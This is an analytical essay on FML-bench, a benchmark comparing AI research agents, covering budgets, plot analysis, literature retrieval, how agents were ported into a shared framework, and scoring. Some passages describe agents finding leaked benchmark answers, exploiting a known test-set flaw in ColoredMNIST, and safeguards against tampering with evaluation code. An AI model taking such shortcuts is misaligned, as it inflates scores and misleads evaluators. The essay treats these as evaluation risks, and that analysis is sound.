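FML-bench sets its budget in steps, so an agent could write a long manuscript without running fewer experiments. Under other kinds of budget, writing can leave less for the search. Suppose two agents use the same search strategy, each has $20, and an experiment costs 20 cents. The agent that only searches can run 100 experiments, while the one that sets aside $5 for writing and review can run 75. If the second agent scores lower, a reader may wrongly attribute the difference to its search strategy.

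The money and time an agent uses to write a paper matter only if it would otherwise have spent them on experiments. The agents in the main case studies by Kirgis and colleagues used less than half of their $3,000 and finished with hours left, so writing did not force them to stop experimenting. In ResearchArena, all three agents spent most of their time on experiments and almost none on revising their own work, so a budget in hours would probably have penalized them only slightly for writing a paper.

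Separate budgets are another way to control for this. Fujimura allows 12 hours for everything up to the first draft and another two for responding to the review. Responding to the review therefore can't take time from the original experiments, although writing the draft still can.

### Plot analysis inside the search

Plot analysis is harder to separate from the search. For example, the version of The AI Scientist v2 that Yamada and colleagues describe uses plots in several of its decisions.

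Its search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research idea, and testing which components matter. Each stage grows a tree in which every node is an experiment with its code, results and plots. When an experiment runs successfully, the system plots the results and passes the plots to a vision-language model. If the model finds a problem, such as a missing legend or a misleading graph, the system marks the node as buggy, as it does when code crashes.

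This label affects what the system tries next. With a fixed probability, the system selects a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model selects a working node to improve, based on the measured performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, a language model also picks the node where the next stage will start, and the system abandons the other branches.

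The version in FML-bench instead selects the working node with the best validation score. For example, suppose one experiment on ColoredMNIST reaches 70% validation accuracy but its plot lacks a legend, while another reaches 65% with a clear plot. FML-bench's version would build on the first experiment. The original would mark the first experiment as buggy, then either try to fix its plot or build on the second.

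In the original AI Scientist v2, plot analysis helps determine which nodes the system repairs and which it extends, so it is part of the selection rule as well as idea generation. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it can inform new ideas but classify it as separate from the core search decision, which is only partly right for the original v2. The FML-bench results for v2 therefore describe a tree search guided by a single score, which is closer to AIDE's method than the original was.

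There is still a good reason to remove plot analysis. The AI Scientist v1 does not look at plots, so if v2 did better with a vision-language model, the advantage could come from the plots rather than the tree search. Zou and colleagues also point out that external services can vary in availability and quality. Giving every agent the same plot analysis as part of the shared infrastructure would remove the unequal access, but it would also give some agents information they were never designed to use.

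It is hard to predict whether plot analysis would raise or lower v2's score on FML-bench. Fixing a legend doesn't improve test accuracy, and each fix that reruns the experiment would use one of the agent's 100 steps. But a plot can reveal mistakes that can't be seen in a single number. If a program gave every ColoredMNIST image the same answer, a plot of its predictions would show this. An agent that noticed might discard the program, which would be better research but could lower its benchmark score, because a constant answer scores well above the baseline.

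#### How much plot feedback can add

*Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) tested the effect of plots more directly. It introduced ten tasks in which an agent receives a dataset and a standard model that does not fit it, and has to discover what kind of model produced the data. The topics include oscillators, epidemics, light spectra and the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

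In one task, the standard model describes a spectral line as a single smooth peak. The agent fits this model and plots the result. The vision-language model detects a dip in the middle of the peak and a W-shaped pattern in the errors, and recommends further exploration. Another agent then proposes five models, including the original, and the system fits them all. The vision-language model compares the fits and selects the correct model, a peak with absorption at its center. Plot analysis here both triggers new experiments and selects the final model, so it is hard to separate from the search.

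Gandhi and colleagues also ran the same workflow without images. The language model that judged the results received summary statistics instead of plots. GPT-4.1 wrote the code in both versions. The table shows how many of the ten tasks the system solved, with one run per task.

| Model judging the results | With statistics only | With plots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |

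These are the fairest comparisons in the study because they keep the judge model and the workflow the same. Gandhi and colleagues also report that coding agents without feedback solved only two or three tasks. Those agents also lacked the rest of the workflow, so the larger gap does not measure the effect of plots.

With plots, the system solved two more tasks when GPT-4o was the judge and three more when Gemini was, and it still solved every task it had solved with statistics alone. These results are encouraging but could easily be luck. If plots made no difference and each changed result was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all the changes would be gains one time in four with GPT-4o and one time in eight with Gemini. The task with the dip in the spectral line does not show a benefit from plots either, since the system also solved it from statistics.

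The benefit may also be smaller on FML-bench. Gandhi and colleagues chose problems that can be solved from the shape of the data, and their system checks each plot against scientific expectations for that problem. On FML-bench, agents try to improve a score they can already see. Gandhi and colleagues also note that The AI Scientist v2 uses its vision-language model to correct errors, not to suggest new directions.

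## Does literature retrieval help the search or confound the comparison?

Literature retrieval can do both. Papers can give an agent ideas it would not have had otherwise, which makes retrieval part of how it searches. But an agent can also win because it has a better search engine, or because it finds a published method that already beats the baseline.

Zou and colleagues removed literature retrieval, as they did plot analysis, because it relies on outside services that vary in availability and quality. How much the removal weakens an agent depends on when the agent reads papers and what it does with them.

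### How agents retrieve papers

In The AI Scientist v1, retrieval mainly serves as a filter that removes unoriginal ideas before the experiments begin.

Other systems read papers before they propose anything. One is BRED, which Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, built to study how an agent should decide what to do after each batch of experiments. A language model chooses whether to start a new approach from the baseline code, add a new mechanism to the best code so far, refine that code, or stop. The first two choices trigger a literature search:

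1. A planner writes six queries, each phrased like the title of a paper. Its prompt includes the task, the goal for the next batch and a record of everything the system has tried.
2. For each query, the system searches an index of arXiv papers for texts with a similar meaning, and a second model reorders the matches. This step returns up to 30 papers.
3. A language model ranks the papers by relevance, then ranks the top 15 again, this time also by how useful they would be for generating ideas. Its instructions tell it to ignore date, venue, citations and the authors' reputation.
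4. The system downloads papers in ranked order until it has the full text of three. The model summarizes each paper's main idea, method, results and reusable techniques.
5. The summaries of the main ideas go into a prompt that drafts one research idea per query. A second prompt adds the summaries of the methods and the current code, and the model works out the details.
6. A reviewer model scores each idea for feasibility and for whether it builds on a technique from the retrieved papers. BRED runs the most feasible ideas, giving priority to those that pass on both counts.

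BRED can therefore read up to 18 papers in full before a single batch of experiments, and it favors ideas that build on them. The AI Scientist v1, by contrast, rejects ideas that resemble published work too closely.

Without retrieval, BRED would lose its main source of new mechanisms, while The AI Scientist v1 would lose only its novelty check. Losing that check might even raise its score on FML-bench, because a novelty filter can discard the ideas most likely to work, and the benchmark gives known methods as much credit as new ones.

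### Outside services

The concern about outside services is reasonable because the experiments took so long. FML-bench's main comparison had 324 runs that averaged about 30 hours each. Over that much time, a service can go down, limit requests or change its rankings, so agents that run at different times may not see the same papers. The 2025 version of the study had a similar problem when failures of Weco's servers cut some of AIDE's runs short.

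Services also differ in quality when they are working. *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models find scientific papers. It contains 600 requests for one specific paper, some of which have no correct answer, and 400 requests for every paper that meets a set of conditions. The models search more than three million arXiv papers.

For four of the models, the researchers replaced the academic search tool with general web search and kept the rest of the agent the same. Average accuracy on the single-paper requests fell from 5.4% to 4.0%. On the other requests, the average overlap between the agent's list and the correct one fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. All four models did worse with web search on both kinds of request. Two research agents that search for improvements in the same way could therefore score differently if one used academic search and the other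 used web search.

#### How reliable is retrieval?

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy on single-paper requests in the main experiment, at 9.4%. GPT-5.4, the backbone model in FML-bench's main comparison, reached 7.4%. GPT Deep Research, a commercial system, did better, finding 11 of 50 papers on a random sample. Newer models have since come out, so these scores may understate what agents can do now.

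They are also weak evidence of how often a research agent would find something useful. Xiong and colleagues deliberately made the requests hard by leaving out dataset names, main claims and central contributions. One request describes its target partly by the share of variance that three principal components explain. An agent trying to improve a continual-learning method does not need to find one particular paper, because any of several might help.

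More relevant here, repeated attempts found more of the target papers. A single run often missed a paper it could have found because it searched in the wrong direction. Retrieval therefore adds its own chance variation. FML-bench gives each agent only three rounds per task, so one lucky find could noticeably change an agent's average.

#### Unequal access

Agents also differ in how much they read. BRED can read 18 papers before a batch of experiments, while Autoresearch, as FML-bench runs it, keeps only its current best program and reads no papers. A difference in their results could therefore come from the reading as well as from how each agent chooses experiments.

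FML-bench's budget would not correct for this, because reading papers doesn't use any steps. If the budget were in dollars or hours, reading papers would leave less for experiments, just as writing them does.

### Looking up a better method

The baselines in FML-bench are well known, and some are several years old. Its federated learning task, for instance, starts from FedAvg, a 2017 method for training one model across many devices. Researchers have since published many attempts to improve on these baselines, and an agent with a search engine could find one and implement it.

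An improvement from literature retrieval would be real and useful to someone who just wants a better model. But it would reveal little about search topology, since the whole gain could come on the first step.

BRED's work on SST-2, a test of whether a program can tell positive from negative sentences, comes close to this. Besides retrieving papers, BRED starts each task with a survey of published approaches and their reported results. In its first batch of experiments it followed the survey to RoBERTa, an existing language model, and accuracy rose from 91.63% to 94.61%. Eight more batches brought it to 95.07%, so the first batch produced 87% of the total gain. Most of the credit for that first improvement belongs to RoBERTa's developers.

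Looking up a method does not always work, however. On ETTh1, a forecasting task, BRED's first three batches used designs modeled on strong published methods from the survey, and every one did worse than the simple baseline. The first improvement came in the fourth batch, after the controller dropped those designs and targeted relationships between the input variables. The survey may have led BRED to waste three of its ten batches. Unequal access to the literature could therefore distort a comparison in either direction.

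#### Finding the answers to the test

A more serious problem arises when a search turns up the benchmark's answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, defines this as retrieving a source that contains a test question, or a close copy, along with its answer. The agent can then copy the answer instead of working it out.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* tested agents on three popular benchmarks of difficult or factual questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark's dataset, including the correct answers, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell.

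Blocking one site may not be enough. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers anywhere on the web, including forums and exam-preparation sites. They tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and scientific questions, with and without web search. The table gives results for three sets. The last column comes from their counts of questions for which the agent retrieved the answer.

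| Questions | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2% |

MedMCQA is an older benchmark that many websites have copied. When the agent found a leaked answer to a MedMCQA question, it answered correctly about 98% of the time.

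The study estimates that contamination raised scores by up to four percentage points. The effect was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent got 24.8% of all questions right, but 20.8% of those for which its search results showed no sign of a benchmark. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 37 correct answers and the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

Machine learning experiments have no answer key of this kind, but a paper can still reveal too much about the test. Papers on ColoredMNIST, for example, reveal that the link between color and label is reversed in the test set. An agent that read this could write a program that predicts the opposite of the class each color indicated in training. The program would be right 90% of the time on the test set without learning anything about digits. FML-bench offers some protection, because it would select this program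 only if it also did well on the validation data.

FML-bench is public too. Once people publish successful solutions to its tasks, an agent with web access could find those as well.

### Does retrieval improve the results?

The results on medical questions are good evidence that retrieval can help without contamination. On MedXpertQA, web search raised accuracy by 12 points, but the agent found leaked answers for only about 1% of the questions. Even if all of those had changed from wrong to right, they would explain only about one of the 12 points. The detector misses some leaks, but it would have to miss a great many to account for the rest.

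Retrieval is less certain to help a research agent than a system that answers medical questions, where a fact in a paper can answer the question directly. A research agent still has to get a paper's method to work in its own code, and on ETTh1 three such methods did not work.

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) tested retrieval by giving Agent Laboratory, a research agent, an archive of its own earlier reports. They asked it to find prompting methods that would make GPT-4o mini more accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Before planning each project, it reviewed five papers from arXiv and five reports from the archive. Over 40 projects, the best accuracy rose from a baseline of 70.2% to 78.2%.

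When Schmidgall and Moor repeated the experiment without the archive, accuracy leveled off at no more than 73.8%, which is 22 fewer problems solved than with the archive. Three more single-laboratory runs averaged 77.4%, so the first result was probably not just luck. The scores are somewhat inflated because Schmidgall and Moor picked the best method by its accuracy on the same 500 problems, but this applies to both versions.

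However, the agents could search arXiv in both versions. The experiment measured the value of remembering their own previous work. FML-bench counts this kind of memory as part of the search strategy and keeps it, so the 22 problems are not an estimate of what its agents lost.

The best method in the AgentRxiv experiment also shows how hard it is to separate discovery from lookup. It follows several lines of reasoning and combines the model's confidence in each, much like self-consistency, a published family of methods that the agents had read about in their literature review. Schmidgall and Moor consider the method potentially new, but they describe the better discoveries as mostly variations on existing algorithms.

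The ablation of BRED likewise tested memory. The forecasting error on ETTh1 was 0.4299 when the controller saw no record of earlier batches and 0.4172 when it saw the full record. Retrieval and the survey were available in both cases.

BRED searches for papers only in some batches, so its logs provide limited evidence of whether retrieval helps. In each of its four main runs, the batches with retrieval produced at least 79% of the final improvement. But most of these batches came at the start, when improvements are easiest to find, and they were the only ones in which BRED could add a new mechanism. They could therefore have produced most of the improvement even if the papers contributed nothing.

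None of these experiments compares the same research agent with and without access to published papers, so the size of the benefit is unknown. That matters less for The AI Scientist v1, which consults papers only after it has its ideas. In an agent like BRED, retrieval determines which ideas the agent has, so removing it would change the search strategy.

### What the backbone model remembers

Agents without retrieval can still propose published methods from memory, because GPT-5.4 almost certainly learned from papers about FML-bench's datasets and baselines. On ColoredMNIST, for example, an agent can suggest a penalty like that of Invariant Risk Minimization, the method introduced with the dataset, without searching for it. The agent may also already know that the test set reverses the colors.

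An agent can also find published methods in its codebase. FML-bench built some of its tasks on libraries such as Solo-learn, a collection of methods for learning from unlabeled images, so the agent's files may already contain an alternative to the baseline.

Models tend to remember famous papers better than obscure or recent ones, so memory is an uneven substitute for literature retrieval. Xiong and colleagues relied on this when they built their benchmark, preferring papers with 10 to 100 citations, which a model would be unlikely to identify from memory alone. FML-bench's tasks concern established problems, so its agents probably lost less by working without retrieval than they would have on a new topic.

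Agents with the same backbone model have the same memorized knowledge, but they do not use it equally. The AI Scientist v1 prompts the model for a batch of separate ideas at the start, which may elicit many published methods. Autoresearch prompts it for one change at a time to its best program, which may produce more small adjustments.

Zou and colleagues count prompts as part of the search strategy, so this difference is a legitimate part of their comparison, but it affects how far their results generalize. A strategy could rank highly because it is good at getting known methods out of the model, and that advantage would shrink on a problem where no one has published a good method yet.

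### Giving every agent the same library

Evaluators could give every agent access to the same papers instead of removing retrieval. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) provides tools for this, along with more than 2,400 problems that range from finding papers to carrying out a whole research project.

In most of the literature tasks, agents can search a large collection of scientific papers by topic, look for specific passages and follow citations. The tools hide papers published after a cutoff date that differs by task. For example, one set of search problems excludes everything from June 2025 onward, so an agent tested a year later cannot benefit from newer papers.

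The AstaBench leaderboard also labels each agent by whether it uses the standard tools, adds its own tools to the standard date-limited search, or replaces that search entirely. According to Ai2's announcement of the benchmark, *AstaBench* (2025), controlling for tools makes it possible to separate the benefits of an agent's design from those of "privileged access to specialized information sources."

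This deals with most of the concern about outside services, because every agent searches the same collection and new papers do not change the results. It also makes unequal access visible, but three problems remain.

Agents with access to the same library can differ greatly in how well they find papers in it. Asta Paper Finder, which adds its own tools to the standard search, scored much higher at finding papers than ReAct, a simple agent in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Evaluators comparing search strategies would have to decide whether skill at finding papers is part of the strategy.

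A cutoff date also does little to prevent lookup. Bragg and colleagues set their cutoffs around the time they created each task, which excludes later papers that might contain the answers but still allows earlier papers that improve on a baseline. An evaluator would need a cutoff in about 2017 to hide the successors of FedAvg, and the backbone model would still have learned many of them in training.

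The third problem is that AstaBench does not test this on the kind of work FML-bench studies. The standard tools for its end-to-end research tasks include a notebook for running code but not the collection of papers. The agents Ai2 designed for these tasks use their own tools instead.

A simpler option would be to put the same reading list in every agent's task description. BRED's survey works much like this, since Wang, Gan and colleagues kept it identical in every version of their ablation. A fixed list needs no outside service during the run and removes differences in how well the agents search. It would also work for agents such as Autoresearch that have no retrieval step.

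The drawback of a fixed list is that agents could not look for new papers in response to their results, as BRED does when it changes direction. Running each agent with and without the list would therefore measure only how much having papers helps. To measure how much knowing when to look for them helps, evaluators could then add the agent's own retrieval back.

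## How are the agents rebuilt so that only strategy differs?

Zou and colleagues rebuilt six agents inside a shared framework, a process they call porting. Each port keeps its agent's rules for choosing what to try next, and the framework handles everything else. The table shows what they did with each part of an agent.

| Part of the agent | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Search topology, selection rule, memory, prompts, set of operators | Kept |
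| Rule for accepting or rejecting a change | Kept |
| Code editor | Replaced with a shared editor |
| Experiment runner, score display, separation of validation and test data | Replaced with shared versions |
| Paper writing, automated review, literature retrieval, plot analysis | Removed |
| Averaging over several training runs within one step | Removed |

Training involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights, so the same code scores slightly differently each time. Some agents therefore repeat an experiment with several random seeds and average the results. Zou and colleagues argue that this makes a score more precise without changing the direction of the search. That is largely true of The AI Scientist v2, which, according to Yamada and colleagues, repeats an experiment only after selecting it as the best of its stage.

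If an agent averages several runs before choosing a version, the added precision can change where it searches next. Suppose measured accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and an edit truly lowers accuracy by one point. The worse version will score higher about 24% of the time if the agent trains each version once, and about 11% of the time if it averages three runs of each. But averaging would also triple the computation, and the benchmark would need a rule for whether three runs count as one step or three.

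### Separating ideas from code

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe their agent in a notation that helps show where FML-bench separates strategy from infrastructure. Each turn of the search has four operations:

1. *s′* = *f*(*s*, Σ(*T*)). A language model writes new code *s′*, starting from the selected code *s* and a summary Σ of the tree *T*, which contains all earlier attempts.
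2. *v* = *h*(*s′*). The system runs the new code and obtains a score.
3. The system adds the code and its score to the tree.
4. *s* = π(*T*). A fixed rule π selects the code to change next.

In the original AIDE, *f* covers both the idea and the programming, because the model writes a short plan and then the program that carries it out. FML-bench divides *f* into two functions:

*s′* = *edit*(*s*, *g*(*s*, Σ(*T*)))

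Here *g* is the agent's own way of proposing ideas. It produces an instruction in ordinary language, such as "add a penalty for relying on color," which the shared editor turns into code. All six agents use the same *edit* and *h*, while *g*, Σ and π belong to the strategy and differ between agents.

The division requires some rewriting even for an agent whose search rule stays the same. AIDE's original function, *plan_and_code*, wrote the plan and the code together. In the port, one model call writes an instruction and a second writes the code from that instruction alone, so the code can fail to match the idea behind the instruction.

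### One step in the shared framework

The shared editor calls the language model once per edit. If the file has fewer than 500 lines, the model rewrites the whole file. For longer files, it returns only the passages to replace, marked by their position. The editor does not look anything up, compile the code or try again after an error.

The editor never repairs its own work, so a misspelled variable name will reach the experiment runner and crash the program. The crash uses one of the agent's 100 steps without producing a score, and each repair attempt that reruns the command uses another. The agent's rule for handling crashes is therefore an important part of its strategy.

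The editor can change any file listed as editable for the task, so AIDE is no longer limited to one file as it was in the 2025 study.

Three safeguards protect the remaining files, including the data loaders and the scripts that compute the score:

- Before running an edit, the framework scans it for dangerous commands.
- During the run, the code can read the project's version history but cannot change it, so it cannot forge an earlier baseline.
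- After the run, the framework checks that the protected files and the history are intact. If they are not, it undoes the change and counts the step as a violation.

Zou and colleagues write that these measures make it impossible for an agent to tamper with the evaluation code or the correct labels. The protection is at least the same for every agent, which was not the case in 2025.

After each run, every agent sees its score in the same format, along with whether higher or lower is better and whether the code broke one of the task's constraints. In one privacy task, for example, the agent must make a network leak less about its training data while keeping its accuracy within 1% of the baseline. The shared format prevents an agent from doing better just because its original program was better at reading scores from the output.

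### What each agent tries next

Suppose an agent's best ColoredMNIST program has a validation accuracy of 62%, and its next edit produces a program that either crashes or reaches only 58%. The table shows how each port responds.

| Agent | Shape of the search | After a crash | After a score of 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v1 | A separate chain of experiments for each idea | Retries the experiment, up to a limit | Continues the chain from the new program, or starts the next idea if the chain is complete |
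| The AI Scientist v2 | A tree, grown in four stages | Records the failure and returns to the best program in the stage | Does the same |
| AIDE | A tree | Repairs a crashed program or improves the best working one, at random | Usually improves the 62% program |
| AIRA | A tree | Tries other changes to the same program, then selects again | Does the same, after updating the average scores in the tree |
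| Autoresearch | A single line of edits | Tries to repair the program, up to a limit | Restores the 62% program and tries something else |
| OpenEvolve | Several populations | Draws another program to modify | Does the same, but may also keep the 58% program |

#### The AI Scientist v1

The AI Scientist v1 writes all its ideas before it runs any experiments, then tests them one at a time. Within an idea, each experiment builds on the previous one, even if that one made the score worse. The results from one idea don't affect the others.

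If the port keeps the original limits of five experiments per idea and four repairs per experiment, 100 steps are enough for 20 ideas when nothing crashes. If every experiment needs all four repairs, each idea takes 25 steps and the agent can try only four ideas.

Zou and colleagues consider v1 and AIDE their most faithful ports. They compared the search code line by line with the original and report no changes to the algorithm beyond the new infrastructure. But Aider also planned v1's experiments, so replacing it affected the planning as well as the editing.

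The port also leaves out an optional feedback loop that Lu and colleagues described. The original could store finished ideas and their review scores in an archive, which the model could consult when proposing new ideas. The port cannot learn from its earlier projects in this way because all its ideas are written in advance and it has no automated reviewer.

#### The AI Scientist v2

The AI Scientist v2 spends 10 steps on a basic implementation, 20 on tuning its settings, 50 on creative research, and 20 on ablations and refinement. In each stage, it always builds on the program with the best validation score. A language model also keeps a journal of what has worked and failed, and the prompt for each edit includes it.

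The journal helps because the selection rule always picks the best program so far. If an edit to the 62% program fails, the search returns to that program, and the model needs a record of the failure to avoid proposing the same edit again.

Zou and colleagues describe the tree search and the journal as fully preserved. That seems too strong for the tree search. The port selects programs by validation score alone, without the language model that helped the original choose, and the original differed in three other ways:

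- It sometimes chose a crashed program to repair, while the description of the port mentions only the selection of the best-scoring program.
- The system selected several programs at once and ran them in parallel, so it committed to some experiments before seeing the results of others.
- The first two stages could end early. The first ended when a prototype worked, and the second when training had stabilized and the code ran on at least two datasets.

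The port also divides the budget differently. Yamada and colleagues allowed up to 21 programs in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, so the first stage could take 37% of the total. The port gives it 10%, which makes sense because the original had to write a working program from nothing, while FML-bench supplies one.

The last stage, ablation, is harder to justify on FML-bench. The original agent ran ablations to show which components mattered, as evidence for its paper. The port no longer writes a paper but still reserves a fifth of its steps for ablations. An ablation can raise the score if it removes something harmful, though that was not its main purpose.

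#### AIDE

AIDE starts with several separate drafts. It then alternates between improving its best working program and repairing programs that crashed. Each improvement should change only one thing, such as the optimizer, so that the agent can measure its effect. To keep prompts short, AIDE gives the model a summary of earlier attempts with their scores and useful details about errors.

Descriptions of AIDE's repair rule differ. Jiang and colleagues write that AIDE repairs a crashed program whenever an eligible one exists. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a study that visualizes AIDE's searches, describes a random choice between repairing and improving. Zou and colleagues also use a random choice and report matching the original code line by line, so AIDE's code probably differs from its paper.

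*ConflictGuide* (2026), which tests a new kind of feedback for research agents, gives AIDE's settings as a 50% probability of repair and a maximum repair depth of three. With these settings, after a crash in the example, AIDE would have a roughly even chance of attempting a repair or returning to the 62% program. To attempt a repair, it picks a crashed program at random from the ends of its branches, which may be an older failure. If the repair also crashes, AIDE can try to repair that version too, until the chain reaches the depth limit.

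AIDE's drafts are harder to transfer than its repair rule, because the original AIDE writes each draft from scratch as a single file, while an FML-bench task starts from an existing codebase. The FML-bench port still has several drafts, presumably different first changes to the baseline. *ConflictGuide* instead replaces the drafts with one fixed starting program, so two careful ports of AIDE can begin their searches quite differently.

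Zhengyao Jiang, who helped create AIDE, also worked on the 2026 version of FML-bench, so a misunderstanding of AIDE is less likely than a misunderstanding of the other agents.

#### AIRA

AIRA uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It balances two aims: returning to programs that have led to good results, and trying programs it has rarely explored. The standard formula for this balance is UCT:

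*priority* = *average score* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the search has visited a program, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* sets how much the search favors exploration. The search picks the program with the highest priority.

For example, suppose a parent has 22 visits and *c* is 0.5. One of its children has an average score of 0.9 after 20 visits, and another has 0.6 after two. The first has a priority of about 1.10 and the second about 1.22, so the search tries the second, even though its average is lower. If the second child continues to score low, its priority will fall and the search will return to the first.

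AIRA makes several changes to each program it selects and measures each result. It then updates the average scores of the programs above the new one in the tree. AIRA can use the validation score directly as a program's value, whereas a game-playing program might estimate the value of a position by playing the game to the end.

The metrics in FML-bench have very different ranges. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, while the baseline score on the unlearning task is 166.8, so the same value of *c* would produce a lot of exploration on one task and almost none on another. AIRA avoids this by rescaling the observed scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

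After another line-by-line comparison, Zou and colleagues report that the port preserves the selection rule, the expansion into several changes and the updating of averages. They do not explain how the port scores a program that crashes or whether it tries to repair one. If it gives crashes very low scores, the search would be pushed away from promising programs that are difficult to edit.

#### Autoresearch

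*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) changed the most in the rebuild. The original consists of a file of written instructions and a small program that trains a language model. The user opens Claude, Codex or another coding agent in the project folder and asks it to follow the instructions. The agent edits one training file, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. It can run about 100 experiments overnight.

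*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of whether research agents overfit, includes a version of the instructions that describes the loop. The agent thinks of a change, edits the file, saves a version, runs the experiment and logs the result. It keeps the change if the score is better and restores the earlier version if the score is worse or the program crashed. It must then repeat the loop without stopping.

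Zou and colleagues turned this kind of written procedure into a fixed program. The language model still proposes changes, but ordinary code decides whether to keep them. The program accepts a change only if the validation score strictly improves, and it makes a limited number of attempts to repair a crash. It also prevents the model from ending the search early, as Claude Code often did in the 2025 study.

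The port also loses abilities that came with the coding agent. *RoboPhD* (2026), a paper on evolving agents when evaluations are expensive, describes the original Autoresearch as a single Claude Code session. There, the model can remember its earlier reasoning, open files and run commands before starting an experiment. In the port, only the current best program carries over from one step to the next.

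If the model sees nothing about rejected changes, it could keep proposing the same ones. It is unclear how often this happens, because Zou and colleagues also write that the framework adds any history of earlier steps to the prompt. *RoboPhD* kept the continuous session when it adapted Autoresearch to other tasks, so its version and the FML-bench version share a rule for accepting changes but differ in memory and tools. The FML-bench results are best understood as results for greedy hill-climbing, which accepts only immediate improvements, and not for the agent that Karpathy released.

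#### OpenEvolve

OpenEvolve maintains several populations of programs, called islands. It sorts each island's programs into a grid of 25 cells by code length and by how much they differ from other programs, and keeps the best program in each cell. This method is called MAP-Elites.

OpenEvolve can therefore keep a new program that scores 58% alongside one that scores 62%, if the new program is much longer and its cell is empty. A later edit might make it better than the current leader. This could not happen in Autoresearch, which would already have discarded the program.

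OpenEvolve chooses the next program to modify from an archive of the best programs on all islands 70% of the time. It picks a random program from the current island 20% of the time, and for the remaining 10% it samples from that island, favoring better programs. At regular intervals, each island sends its top programs to its two neighbors.

OpenEvolve usually runs for more than 100 steps. An example configuration on its project page has 1,000 iterations, a population of 500, five islands, and migration every 20 generations. With 100 steps, this population would never fill up. Each island would get about 20 new programs, so if the migration interval counts generations on a single island, programs would migrate about once.

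Zou and colleagues therefore changed the population size and migration interval so the islands would have time to exchange programs. They kept the grid, the sampling rule and the ring of islands. The original can also use several language models at once and include error messages from earlier programs in later prompts. The port uses one model, like the other agents, and Zou and colleagues do not say whether it includes the error messages.

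#### Missing settings

The paper reports the sampling percentages for OpenEvolve and the stage budgets for The AI Scientist v2. It names other settings without giving their values, including the number of ideas in v1, the number of drafts and the probability of repair in AIDE, and the number of changes AIRA makes to each program. An agent's behavior can depend heavily on such settings. For example, if v1 has only a few ideas, it might use them all before the budget runs out. The benchmark's code is public, so readers can look for the values there.

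### Lighter ways to adapt an agent

Researchers can also leave an agent mostly intact. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical tasks, runs AIDE and The AI Scientist v2 using each agent's own code. It disables AIDE's final report and v2's writing and review, and makes small corrections to how both agents handle failed programs and incompatible scores. It limits time to 12 hours instead of giving every agent the same number of steps.

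This approach keeps each agent closer to the one its developers released. The AI Scientist v2, for example, still works on four experiments at once and repeats the best experiment of each stage with three seeds. But the agents also keep their own ways of writing code, so a difference in their scores could come from programming as well as search.

*ConflictGuide* runs the same port of AIDE with two kinds of feedback and compares the results. Flaws in the port matter less here because both conditions share them. But this comparison cannot show whether AIDE's tree search is better than another agent's population-based search, which would require porting both agents.

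### The experiment

The main experiment uses 18 tasks from 10 areas of machine learning.

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Generalization | Classify digits when color is misleading (ColoredMNIST); classify images in a style absent from training |
| Data efficiency | Learn image classes from a few examples; classify images in 100 classes using only 200 labels |
| Representation learning | Improve two methods of learning from unlabeled images |
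| Continual learning | Learn new classes without forgetting old ones, with and without stored examples |
| Causality | Estimate how a treatment affects individuals; recover a network of causes from data |
| Robustness | Defend against poisoned training data; detect images unlike those in training |
| Privacy | Hide which images were in the training data; improve accuracy under a formal privacy guarantee |
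| Fairness | Reduce group differences in predictions from criminal justice data and census data |
| Unlearning | Make a language model forget facts about fictional authors |
| Federated learning | Train one model across 20 clients with different data |

Zou and colleagues chose tasks for which one validation run takes at most 40 minutes on a single graphics processor. At that limit, 100 runs take just under three days. The short runs make it practical to repeat searches, but they exclude methods whose advantages appear only in large models or after long training.

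Each of the six agents ran three times on each of the 18 tasks, for a total of 324 runs. Every run used GPT-5.4 as the backbone model and the same type of graphics processor, Nvidia's A100. The runs would have taken about 400 days if done one after another, which helps explain why each agent ran only three times per task.

Later work can add agents to the comparison because the tasks and procedure are fixed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* did this with its human-designed agent.

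### Normalized test improvement

The tasks use different metrics, so the benchmark converts each test result to a normalized improvement:

*improvement* = max(0, (*p*<sub>agent</sub> − *p*<sub>baseline</sub>) / |*p*<sub>best</sub> − *p*<sub>worst</sub>|)

Here *p*<sub>agent</sub> is the agent's test score, *p*<sub>baseline</sub> is the score of the original code, and *p*<sub>best</sub> and *p*<sub>worst</sub> are the best and worst possible scores. If lower scores are better, the numerator becomes *p*<sub>baseline</sub> − *p*<sub>agent</sub>.

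On ColoredMNIST, The AI Scientist v2 had an average improvement of 0.245. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, so the denominator is 1 and the improvement equals the gain in accuracy. The baseline was 0.287, so the average accuracy was 0.287 + 0.245 = 0.532.

On CausalML, the task of estimating treatment effects, the score is an average error. The best possible error is 0, but there is no worst possible error because an estimate can be arbitrarily far off. Zou and colleagues therefore use the baseline error of 1.328 as the worst value, so the improvement equals the share of the baseline error that the agent removed.

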